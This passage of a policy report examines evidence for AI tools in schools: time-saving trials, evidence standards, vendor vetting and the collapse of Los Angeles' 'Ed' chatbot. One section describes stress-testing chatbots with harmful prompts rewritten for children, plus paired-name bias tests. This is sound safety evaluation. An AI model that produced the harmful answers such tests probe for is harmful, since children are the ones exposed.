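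The Aila trial covered more subjects than the ChatGPT trial. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* describes a ten-week trial at 86 primary schools in autumn 2025, with teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11. The foundation, a charity that pays for trials in English schools, gave a grant of £433,589. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which had also run the ChatGPT trial, evaluated it. Teachers assigned to Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation and the others about 3.3, a difference of 49 minutes, and the Aila group's materials were no worse.

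Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, yet their preparation time was 24% lower. This may be because they saved Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take longest. They may also have used other AI tools more than the comparison group did, since both groups were free to use them, or recorded less time because they knew which group they were in. Both trials relied on weekly diaries, which are also self-reports, but teachers only had to recall the past week, not imagine a week without AI. Schools in the Aila trial were offered up to £130 per teacher for completing every diary and sharing lesson plans, regardless of what the diaries contained, according to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*.

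### Why the figures do not line up

| Source and weekly saving | Whose average | Compared with | Tasks counted | Who paid or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 10 hours | 100 pilot teachers | No group mentioned | Any use of Gemini | Google and the schools' technology service |
| SchoolAI: 7 hours | 756 teachers | No group mentioned | Planning, adapting work, grading, administration, contact with parents | The vendor |
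| Gallup: 5.9 hours | Weekly AI users | Teachers' own guess | Six tasks, including grading and administration | Gallup and a foundation |
| Education Endowment Foundation: 49 minutes | Everyone assigned to Aila | Teachers free to use other AI | Lesson preparation, all subjects | A charity, with an independent evaluator |
| Roy and colleagues: 25.3 minutes | Everyone assigned to ChatGPT | Teachers asked to avoid AI | Preparing science lessons for two year groups | Two charities, with an independent evaluator |

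The 5.9-hour and 49-minute figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not show that teachers exaggerate sevenfold. The trials left out grading and administration, where AI may save much more time. They also averaged over everyone given the tool, including those who hardly used it, while Gallup's headline figure covers only regular users. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since the summer of 2024.

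For a district that plans to buy licences for all its teachers, though, the right average is the one across all teachers. The comparison group also matters. If teachers already use free chatbots, a paid licence adds only the time it saves beyond what the chatbots save, which is closer to what the Aila trial measured.

Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours is fairly high even for a self-report. Kenney, in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, reports a British survey from June 2026 in which 39% of teachers who used AI daily or weekly said they saved one or two hours a week, and only 7% said more than five. The two surveys differ in country, year and wording, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap.

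### Time saved and hours worked

The same survey shows why saving time on a task may not shorten a teacher's week. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,033 UK teachers. Of those who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, 40% saw no change and 9% said it had added to it. But only 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. Most felt that other demands had taken up the time they saved. The survey's sponsors, the education technology trade show Bett and the computer maker Lenovo, had no obvious reason to want this result (Bett, *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom*, 2026).

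A year earlier, 34% of teachers who used AI had reported a lighter workload and 3% had reported a heavier one, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*. Both groups have grown since.

The saved time can still be useful. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically spent it on other planning and teaching tasks, or cut their workload. None of these studies measured whether pupils learn more as a result. But a board that buys a tool to stop teachers from leaving should ask about total hours, because making worksheets faster does little for retention if a new duty fills the time saved. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports that England's Department for Education will judge its £23 million testbed of classroom technology partly on workload.

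Some of the saved hours may come from uses that would fail a safety review. Poet and Aston advise against writing pupil reports with ChatGPT, because such tools usually keep what users type and may be trained on it. Yet in the 2026 survey, 39% of teachers who used AI wrote reports with it, and 13% used it for documents on pupils with special educational needs. A managed service with a strict contract may make these uses acceptable. Until a district has one, it should not count those hours as a benefit.

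### What Northern Ireland decided

The Education Authority supplies technology to all of Northern Ireland's schools, which number about 1,200 and have 21,000 teachers. In December 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that the authority planned to expand Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in schools while a research study examined its impact. The study was unlikely to stop the expansion, because it was meant to verify the effect on pupils independently while also "sharing success stories".

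Google published its account of the Gemini pilot in November 2025, with a plan to train more teachers. On 6 May 2026, Education Minister Paul Givan announced £10.7 million for AI licences for all teaching staff in every school. His main reasons, given in the Department of Education's *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training for Northern Ireland* (2026), were that an independent review of teachers' workload had highlighted the potential of generative AI, and that many teachers were already using public tools and he wanted that use to be safe. He cited no measured time saving. *AI in NI schools* (2026), a critique on the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole, reports that the Education Authority pointed to a single study of Copilot when it announced the rollout of Copilot and Gemini. The supplier had funded that study, which recorded what participants believed.

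The sum is about £510 per teacher. The Aila trial cost about 4% of the total sum, so cost is very unlikely to have been what prevented a randomised trial.

The Department of Education issued its guidance on AI five days after the announcement, according to *AQW 48470/22-27* (2026), a written question from Northern Ireland Assembly member Patsy McGlone. The delay probably did little harm, though it looks careless, because teachers were to get access in phases during the 2026/27 school year. The department's *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells schools to use AI to save time on routine administrative tasks and to monitor the impact of their own policies. A school that does not log its teachers' hours before the licences arrive will have no baseline for measuring time saved, which was the problem in American Samoa.

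Pupils got one tool sooner than the minister's plans suggest. In June 2026 the Education Authority's *EdIS Newsletter* (2026) announced that NotebookLM, a Google study tool that works from documents the user supplies, was now available to all post-primary pupils. The authority called its pilot successful and cited favourable feedback from pupils and teachers. That same month, Givan told McGlone that he intended to run a pilot with up to 2,000 pupils on the impact and feasibility of giving them safe generative AI, though he may have had other tools in mind.

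There was adoption pressure. Teachers were overworked and already using AI. The suppliers were partners in the pilots, and Microsoft was also a partner in the launch events for principals. Missing information explains some of the outcome, because the English trials had tested other products. But the authority had two pilots and enough time to collect better information. No dated record shows that anyone cut a safety check short, so the evidence that pressure caused the outcome is weak. It is clearer that Northern Ireland committed the money without a controlled measurement of what it would gain.

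### What a delay costs

An inflated time saving can weaken a safety check even if nobody intends it to, because the saving is what a school system gives up while it waits. A check is worth its delay if

p × r × H > w × G

Here p is the chance that the tool has a serious defect, r is the share of the harm that the check would prevent, H is the size of the harm, w is the delay in weeks, and G is the weekly gain from using the tool. H and G have to be in the same unit, either money or hours.

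In a district with 1,000 teachers, a review that delays a tool by 12 weeks would lose teachers 70,800 hours if the tool saves each of them 5.9 hours a week. The loss would be about 22,700 hours if only the 32% who are weekly users save that much, and 9,800 hours if the tool saves 49 minutes a week per teacher.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the tool has a 10% chance of a serious defect. The defect would do as much harm as losing 20 hours for each of the district's 15,000 pupils, or 300,000 hours in total, and the review would prevent half of that harm. On average, the review would then prevent harm equivalent to 0.1 × 0.5 × 300,000 = 15,000 lost hours.

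| Assumed saving | Hours lost in 12 weeks | Is the 12-week review worth it? | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 hours for every teacher | 70,800 | No | 2.5 weeks |
| 5.9 hours for 32% of teachers | About 22,700 | No | About 8 weeks |
| 49 minutes for every teacher | 9,800 | Yes | About 18 weeks |

The tool and its risks are the same in each row, so the verdict on the review changes only because the belief about time saved changes.

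An auditor can use this to tell pressure from ignorance. A board that had never heard of the trials lacked information. But if the staff had both kinds of figure and put only the larger one in the board paper, pressure becomes a more likely explanation, and the drafts and emails may confirm it.

The other terms should be checked just as carefully. If the district would go ahead whatever the review found, r is zero and the review is not worth a day's delay. Only weeks in which teachers would have used the tool count towards w, so if a 12-week review starts just before the summer holiday, teachers may lose only two or three weeks of use. G should be net of the time teachers spend checking and correcting the tool's output.

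### What the formula leaves out

A single total in hours doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Teachers receive most of the saved time, while pupils bear most of the harm if a tool leaks their records or gives them false feedback. Pupils may also benefit if teachers spend the saved time on them, but nobody guarantees this. A parent could reasonably say that saving 10,000 teacher hours doesn't make up for exposing one child's psychological report, which no one can undo. A board can respect that view by treating certain harms as unacceptable however many hours a tool saves, and using the formula only for the rest.

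The values of p and H are also guesses, since a new product has little record to base them on, and the people guessing often want the tool. A review is partly meant to estimate p, so a low estimate made beforehand is a poor reason to skip the review.

Some of the factors the formula omits count against delay, such as the staff time that reviews take. Waiting also does not keep AI out of classrooms if teachers already use public chatbots. If the approved tool protects pupils' data better than those chatbots do, each week of delay prolongs a risk as well as postponing a benefit. This was the stronger part of Givan's argument, and a district can test it by asking teachers which AI tools they use now and what they type into them.

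### When waiting is the wrong choice

Someone in favour of fast adoption can accept all of this and still object to the delay. Both trials found that the tools saved time, with no sign of worse materials. Even at 49 minutes each, the savings in the example add up to 9,800 hours, about seven years of a teacher's contracted time. Almost all teachers in the Aila trial said lesson planning caused them stress. The trials may also understate the gain, because they counted only preparation time and teachers used the tools for a minority of their lessons.

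A district should not hold up a low-risk tool for months because a committee is slow to meet, but it should review the tool quickly rather than skip the review. The measured savings came from planning lessons, which needs no pupil data, so a district could allow that use early and wait until the privacy review is done before allowing the tool for grading, reports and special-needs documents.

Even for lesson planning, schools need to take some care over which teachers use AI first. In both trials, teachers who were less sure of their subject saved the most time. Poet and Aston point out that these teachers may also find it harder to check what the AI has written.

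## Judging the evidence that a tool helps pupils learn

Teachers can roughly judge whether a tool saves them time. It is much harder for them to judge whether it helps pupils learn more, because most pupils make some progress every term whatever software they use. To measure a tool's effect, researchers have to compare pupils who use it with similar pupils who don't, and they have rarely done this for AI tools.

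An evidence standard makes that comparison a condition of purchase. The district should write the rule before it hears from vendors and specify what happens if no suitable study exists, because otherwise the rule is only a preference. Someone then has to read the vendor's study and check whether the researchers tested the version on sale, with pupils like the district's own, and what the comparison group did instead. They also need to check whether pupils took the final test without the tool and whether the average includes those who gave up on it.

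The available research often doesn't closely match the pupils who will use a tool. An August 2026 review from the London School of Economics drew on 56 earlier reviews, only four of which specifically included children with special educational needs, according to Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown*. The amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes, so a trial is warranted for a compulsory reading programme for 10,000 pupils but not for an optional spelling game.

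### The four tiers in American law

The best-known evidence standard for schools is in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on school funding. Congress defined "evidence-based" at four levels.

| Tier | What has to exist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | One well-run randomised trial with a statistically significant gain | One good result is enough |
| 2. Moderate | The same, from a study that compares users with similar non-users without assigning them by chance | The groups may differ in ways nobody measured |
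| 3. Promising | The same, from a study that correlates use with results and adjusts for known differences | Keener pupils may simply use the tool more |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | A case, based on good research, that the product is likely to help, plus continuing efforts to study its effects | Nobody needs to have tested the product |

The Act requires evidence from the top three tiers only for spending from the school improvement funds for low-performing schools, which come from about 7% of each state's main federal grant for poorer pupils. Where other programmes in the Act call for evidence, fourth-tier evidence is usually enough. The Act sets no evidence condition on what a district buys with state or local money.

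Suppose a vendor sells an AI maths tutor that no researcher has tested. The company draws a diagram linking instant hints to more practice and then to higher scores. It cites research showing that feedback from human tutors helps pupils, and it promises to study its own product. That can satisfy tier four, even though none of the cited research is about AI tutors. The tier is sensible because without it no school could be the first to try anything. But if the district never asks for the results of the promised study, it will have no evidence about the tool beyond the vendor's diagram.

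The upper tiers also have a gap, because they don't consider how many studies were run to get a successful one. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Half of these chance results would favour the product, so a single study of a useless product has about a 2.5% chance of finding a significant gain. If ten separate studies test it, the probability that at least one finds such a gain is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Federal guidance from 2016 partly addresses this by telling districts to look for large samples and contrary findings, but it is not binding. A board can ask the vendor for every study of the product, including unpublished ones.

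### The What Works Clearinghouse

Few districts employ anyone who can judge a trial, so in 2002 the US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to do it for them. Its reviewers searched for existing studies of a product and rated each one on its methods. A randomised trial could earn the top rating if few participants had dropped out. A study without random assignment could earn at most the second-highest rating, and only if the groups being compared were similar at the start. UNESCO (2023) cites the clearinghouse's finding that less than 2% of the education interventions it assessed had strong or moderate evidence of effectiveness.

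In February 2025 the department cancelled 89 research contracts, including work for the clearinghouse, and in March it dismissed most of the staff of its research institute. Past reviews stayed online, but the cuts interrupted the production of new ones just as schools were taking up AI. A missing entry doesn't show whether a tool works. The cuts left buyers with less information, but pressure on districts played no part in the cuts.

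### What happened when the government tested software

*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, published in 2007, reports a large federal trial of classroom software that Congress ordered in the No Child Left Behind Act. Mark Dynarski and colleagues tested 16 products, which they chose from more than 160 submissions partly on the basis of earlier evidence. The trial covered 33 districts, 132 schools, 439 teachers and about 9,400 pupils in the 2004–05 school year. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned teachers either to use a product or to teach as usual, which could include using other software.

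The products made no statistically significant difference to average test scores in any subject or grade. The differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Vendors could object that pooling the results hid the good products, and that teachers were still learning to use the products.

The 2009 report, by Larissa Campuzano and colleagues, addressed both objections. It gave separate results for ten products, and one of them, a fourth-grade reading product called LeapTrack, had a significant positive effect. By the calculation above, ten products with no effect would produce at least one such result about 22% of the time, so LeapTrack's result is weaker evidence than it would be if LeapTrack were the only product tested. A second year of experience made no significant difference to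 the products' effects in reading, but the effects got worse in sixth-grade maths and better in algebra.

Nobody appears to have tracked whether districts dropped the products that failed, but classroom software continued to sell. *Inflating the Software Report Card*, a 2011 *New York Times* article by Trip Gabriel and Matt Richtel, put sales at $2.2 billion a year and described vendors promoting products with claims that the federal reviews did not support.

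### How few buyers insist on research

UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023) reports that only 11% of teachers and administrators surveyed in 17 US states requested peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. The original finding, from a 2017 survey led by Michael Kennedy of the University of Virginia, was slightly different. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Peer-Reviewed Research Not a Must-Have for Many K-12 Officials*, 11% said they would reject a product without such research, 41% gave it strong consideration, 41% considered it but did not think it essential, and 7% would buy the product anyway.

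The 515 survey respondents were not a representative sample, since the organisers spread the link through social media, discussion boards and their own contacts. People who answer a survey about research probably value it more than most, so the true share could be even lower. On the other hand, *How Much Do Educators Care About Edtech Efficacy?* (Abamu, 2017) reports that 76% of respondents made purchases or advised on them, so about a quarter had no part in purchasing.

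UNESCO also states that 7% of education technology companies in the United Kingdom had run randomised trials and 12% had used third-party certification. It gives no date, sample size or source beside these figures, so they deserve less weight than the American one, but they fit the incentives Kennedy described. A start-up has little reason to run a trial if its customers don't insist on one, because although a good result would help it sell, a disappointing one could badly damage it.

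In a survey of more than 1,100 American educators, 91% relied heavily on general web searches for evidence and almost half on vendors' reports (eSchool News, *Educators report low confidence in ed tech research*, 2018). Only 24% thought vendors were well equipped to do reliable research, so many were using reports from vendors whose research they had doubts about. Convenience may explain this, as educators in another survey, reported by K-12 Dive, gave research middling marks for being timely, easy to find and easy to apply.

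### How officials weigh a study

Even a board that receives good evidence may misread it. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked officials and development practitioners to estimate what a programme achieved, showed them study results, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to the margin of error. A board with both habits would be too impressed by a small vendor study with a spectacular result.

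Nozomi Nakajima (2021) ran survey experiments with American state and district education leaders for *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*. When choosing between hypothetical studies, the leaders preferred large studies that covered several sites in places like their own. They cared little whether a study was randomised or correlational. They revised their beliefs when they saw results, which is encouraging. But a vendor could meet their stated preferences with usage data from 200 districts and no comparison group.

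Teachers might ask better questions, but administrators seldom consult them. In *Practitioner Voices Summit*, Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026) gave 61 American maths educators two days to work out how they would judge an AI tool. The educators produced more than 200 criteria, covering the process of using a tool as well as its output. One participant said that AI "kind of breathes down all of our backs".

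### How pressure lowers the standard

A hurried buyer seldom abandons the demand for evidence openly. It is easier to accept something weaker in its place.

Vendor-funded research is the most respectable substitute for an independent trial. Rebecca Wolf and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse and found substantially larger average effects when developers had done or commissioned the study. They also found evidence that better programmes did not fully explain the difference. A board need not dismiss a study because a vendor funded it, but should expect an independent trial to find a smaller effect.

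Testimonials are weaker evidence because the vendor chooses who gives them. In *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues, 2026), one English primary school leader said that vendors naturally offer their most successful customers as references, so the school looks for its own. Even then, a tool that suits one school may not suit another.

Many sales presentations treat usage as if it were learning. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt points out that studies of online maths programmes often report gains only for pupils who used them as much as the vendor recommended. In some cases these were about 5% of the pupils with access, though a district pays for all of them. The pupils who met the recommendation may be more motivated or better supported at home, and would probably have done well anyway.

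The last substitute is a result from an older version of the product. A trial of the original software may still be sound, but it did not test a chatbot added later. EdSurge reported in September 2026 that EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, had examined ten providers that had added AI to their products and found that one offered third-party evidence that the AI features improved results. A Pennsylvania principal told EdSurge that some tools his school already used turned out to contain AI that nobody had mentioned.

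Bolibruchova and colleagues, who wrote for England's Department for Education, interviewed 14 experts and people at 20 schools and 24 suppliers. Some schools said that accountability and curriculum pressures could force them to rush decisions and skip consultation to put in a quick fix. One academy trust said that hype had occasionally led to purchases that bypassed due diligence, and it responded by vetting every tool centrally. These accounts are direct testimony that pressure displaced a check, but they lack the dates and product names an auditor would want. The interviews support other explanations at least as strongly. Schools lacked time and expertise, and much of the research was scattered, outdated or written by vendors.

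### What trials of AI tools have found

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an instructive trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not answers. After each practice session, every pupil took an exam without help.

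Practice scores were 48% higher with the standard chatbot than with books and notes, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as the book group. A district that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools successful, even though the standard chatbot had harmed learning and the tutor had made no measurable difference. Asking pupils would not have revealed this harm, because those who had used the standard chatbot did not think they had learned less.

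*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), also found that people learned less when AI did part of the work. In the study, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, and those without one scored 67%. The sample was small, and the subjects were adults rather than schoolchildren.

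Other trials found gains. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a typical pupil to about the 62nd percentile. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the gain reflects the extra teaching time as well as the chatbot.

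Google and the maths platform Eedi (2025) ran a trial of Google's AI tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had worked with the AI tutor solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with human tutors. The vendors ran the trial themselves, and a human tutor checked every AI message before a pupil saw it. The trial therefore did not test what a school would get if it bought the AI tutor without human supervision.

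These trials differ too much to average. They suggest that learning depends heavily on whether the tool makes pupils do the thinking, and on the adults involved. They last weeks, so they cannot show what years of use would do. In June 2026, England's main funder of school trials opened a £2.5 million research fund to fill what it called an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning, including whether pupils let AI do their thinking (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). In September, a new American portal that reviews AI learning tools found strengths in some products but warned that others could hurt achievement (Schwartz, 2026, *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses of a Collection of AI Learning*).

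### Whether trials are too slow

Vendors and many officials object that a product will have changed by the time a trial reports. According to UNESCO, education technology products last an average of 36 months before they change, and AI tools change faster. Kennedy noted that research, peer review and publication can take years. *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026), published by England's Department for Education, addresses this problem with eight principles, drawn up by the ministry's advisers, for making policy when technology outpaces research.

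Part of the delay is avoidable. The two English trials of AI for lesson planning ran in schools for only ten weeks, and the first reported its results the same year. Teachers' use of the tool declined during both trials, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, so a shorter trial might have measured use only while teachers were still enthusiastic.

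Those trials measured teachers' time, but learning is harder to measure. A simple trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 3,100 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier test scores lowers that number, and assigning whole classes raises it. A district with 1,750 pupils therefore cannot, on its own, run a conclusive trial of a modest effect, however much time it has. It can join other districts or rely on a state or national body to organise the trial.

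Researchers can also test a design feature that will outlast any one version of a tool. The Turkish trial is still useful even though GPT-4 is now old, because a buyer can check whether any current chatbot gives hints or answers. Newer models may follow their instructions better, however. Vendors also partly control how fast their products change. Lora Kaiser, who heads an American non-profit that studies the market for teaching materials, told EdSurge that schools should be able to choose whether to accept new AI features. A contract that gave schools this choice would keep earlier evidence relevant for longer.

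If a product changes before anyone can test it, a district has a reason to buy less of it, and for a shorter time. The speed of change doesn't justify treating the product as if it had passed a test.

In *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* (2026), Sandra Leaton Gray argues that England has spent 15 years learning to test whether interventions work and may have become very good at answering the wrong questions. She points out that better evidence about products does not by itself overcome educational disadvantage. A trial can also show that a tool raises scores without settling whether the school should want it.

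### England's attempt at a common standard

An expert told Bolibruchova and colleagues that English schools have no common standard for good evidence. To help, the UK government launched a pilot EdTech Evidence Board in January 2025, run by the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body. Companies submitted portfolios of evidence, trained reviewers assessed them, and seven appointed board members ratified the results.

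The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) sets out six entry conditions, including data protection, safety and cyber security, and six core criteria that range from how the company approaches evidence to what impact the product has. Unlike the ESSA tiers, the criteria cover whether anyone has looked for negative effects, for example on pupils' thinking or wellbeing. They are looser in other ways, since they require no particular type of study and reviewers may apply them flexibly. A company can meet the main test of impact with evidence of benefits to teachers, such as a lighter workload, so a product could pass that test without evidence that pupils learn more. The Education Policy Institute's *Edtech decision-making and inclusive practice* (2025) explains that the board also reviewed companies' own research to speed up evaluation.

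Even by these criteria, the evidence was poor. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that the pilot often found it "fragmented" and that most of the companies' claims were "impossible to substantiate". In October 2026 the department said it would consult on a certification scheme, but Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, could report neither its standards nor a start date. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that by November ministers had decided that the department would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if uptake was low.

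Running certification in-house creates a conflict of interest, because the department also promotes classroom technology and funds Oak National Academy, which makes Aila. Unless someone outside makes the decisions, the government will be certifying products that compete with its own.

### Whether a standard has ever stopped a purchase

An evidence standard can change what a district buys when a large grant depends on it. The clearest case involves textbooks and lesson programmes rather than software. Reading First, a federal programme that began in 2002 and paid out about $1 billion a year, required schools to base their teaching on "scientifically based reading research". New York City had already chosen a reading programme, but it bought a different one for several dozen schools to qualify for the money.

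Evidence alone did not decide which reading programmes won support under Reading First, a US federal grant scheme. In 2006 the Department of Education's inspector general found that officials had intervened against particular programmes and had filled a review panel with people who shared their views. The federal evaluation of the scheme in 2008 found no significant gain in pupils' reading comprehension.

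The ESSA tiers have produced no comparable case, at least for AI, which is unsurprising because the top three cover so little spending and a diagram can satisfy the fourth. The English trust that now vets tools centrally compares usage data with mock exam results and says it can discontinue a tool after a pilot, but it gave Bolibruchova and colleagues no example of refusing a tool because it didn't help pupils learn. It would also be hard to tell from the trust's comparison whether a tool had improved results or keen pupils had used it more and would have done well anyway.

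One school in the same study does routinely reject products, but for a reason unrelated to learning. This primary school will not use any outside app that cannot exchange data automatically with its other systems, because its staff would have to enter the data by hand. Staff can check this in minutes, and a bad choice would give them extra work within a week. If a tool teaches nothing, pupils lose out, and the loss may never be noticed.

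## Vetting the product and the company before signing

Even a tool that helps pupils learn can leak their records, and its maker can go bankrupt during the school year, so a district should look into both risks before it signs. Most of this vetting consists of reading documents that the vendor has written or signed. These documents matter because a district can hold a company to a written promise, but they don't show how the software behaves when a ten-year-old uses it.

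### What the documents can show

A data protection agreement sets out which pupil data a vendor may collect, how it may use them and when it must delete them. A careful reader can spot omissions, such as the lack of a ban on training AI models on pupils' essays. Allentown, the Pennsylvania district that bans such training, reviews AI programs in two phases and treats pupils' safety and data security as non-negotiable, Stateline reports. Fixed conditions like these take little effort to apply, because a district can reject a vendor that refuses them without testing the product. But a vendor that accepts the conditions and later breaks them will still pass this check.

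A security questionnaire covers encryption, staff access, subcontractors and server locations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends that vendors also disclose certifications such as SOC 2, in which an outside accountant reports on a company's security controls. A type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A type 2 report is stronger evidence because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Neither type normally covers what data a chatbot sends to an outside AI model. Vendors fill in the questionnaire themselves, so wrong answers go unnoticed unless someone checks them.

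To expose bias, the Federation wants vendors of high-risk systems to disclose how accurate the tool is for different groups of pupils, who tested it, and whether the testers profit from the sale. A vendor that admits nobody has tested the tool on pupils with disabilities gives the buyer useful information. Error rates are most informative for tools that sort or score pupils, and much less so for tools that write advice, because there is no single right answer to compare the advice with.

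A company's accounts can show whether it has the cash to finish the job, but a start-up's own figures are weak evidence. Investors in young companies rely almost exclusively on management for financial data, according to Axios' *AllHere founder arrest shows it's easy for startups to scam VCs* (2024). A district usually has less access than an investor. It can ask for independently audited accounts and, if none exist, pay only on delivery. It should also get the full customer list and call some districts that the vendor didn't suggest as references.

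Contract terms determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong. The Federation's model clauses include a right to an independent audit, vendor liability for breaches caused by its negligence, and certified deletion of data when the contract ends. The audit right helps only if the district uses it. Under the liability clause, a district can recover no more than the vendor's assets and insurance will cover, so the clause gives the least protection with small companies, which are often the most likely to fail.

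### Testing what a tool tells children

To find out how a chatbot behaves, someone has to use it as a pupil would. In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) show one way to do this. They took 200 prompts from existing collections of harmful requests and rewrote them to fit children aged 7 to 12 or teenagers aged 13 to 17. The topics ranged from pranks on classmates to self-harm. Human reviewers labelled the answers on a scale from 0 to 5 that separated firm refusals from vague ones, because a child who gets a vague refusal may keep asking.

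The researchers tested eight families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found what they called critical safety deficiencies. The models were general chatbots, not school products, and their makers have since replaced them. A district can still use the test method after the results are out of date.

*MinorBench* (2025), by Shaun Khoo and colleagues in Singapore, tested six models on about 300 risky questions, using different versions of the background instructions that a developer gives a model before the pupil types anything. Some models refused far more often than others, and the instructions also made a large difference. A vendor that advertises a well-known model has therefore told the district little about safety, so the district needs to test the finished product.

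A teacher who sees only one answer from an AI tool can miss bias that shows up when many answers are compared. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, assessed AI teacher assistants, including MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. Its researchers asked for plans to manage the behaviour of an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading, making the same request 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. Individual plans looked reasonable, but the two sets differed. One plan for "Annie" stressed calm responses that would avoid escalation, while one for "Lakeesha" called for immediate responses. Google switched off its shortcut for creating these plans, and MagicSchool said it could not reproduce the finding.

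Passing a small test is also weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If it gives no harmful answers to 200 risky prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a district whose pupils ask 10,000 such questions a year would get about 150 harmful answers. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what pupils type and that each gets one reply. Children keep asking, so testers should continue some conversations for 20 or 30 turns. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, told Stateline that adults should try AI tools before any pupil does.

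### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025, setting out what suppliers should be able to demonstrate, and reissued them as standards in January 2026. Under the 2025 version, suppliers should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelt words, and alert staff when a pupil looks for it. The expectations also cover privacy, ownership of pupils' work, testing with realistic users, attempts to bypass a tool's restrictions, and the handling of risks and complaints.

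The revision added sections on pupils' thinking, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation, such as flattery that keeps a child chatting. A privacy review would not find these harms. They are also harder to test for, because the standards set few numerical thresholds, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a product passes.

The standards are guidance, so a supplier can legally ignore them unless doing so breaches an existing law, such as data protection law. The department does not certify products against them, although ministers are planning a certification scheme that may change that. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* also promised benchmarks for AI tools that pupils use. Meanwhile, a school can make the standards binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract, and it can ask for the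 test results behind each claim.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles Unified wanted a chatbot, "Ed", that would draw on each pupil's records to answer questions, recommend lessons and remind families about absences. Nobody sold such a product. According to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*, the district ran a competitive tender and considered three companies: AllHere, Afirma and Kokomo 24/7. It chose AllHere, a Boston start-up that Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, had founded in 2016. AllHere's main product sent text messages to reduce absences. In June 2023 the school board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million, and the district eventually paid about $3 million of it.

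Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched Ed on 20 March 2024, with the governor and the mayor present. He said 55,000 pupils in 101 schools would have it immediately and the whole district would have it by autumn. A month later he told a conference that Ed would talk to families in 100 languages and "fall in love with you". A reviewer in England would now have to ask whether a product promoted that way encourages emotional dependence.

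A district official told the Los Angeles Times (*LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot*) that the real chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might otherwise reply "Ask your teacher". By July, the newspaper had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch.

On 14 June 2024, less than three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees. The district says it switched the chatbot off that day because nobody was left to supervise its answers. It also says it had no warning of the company's troubles.

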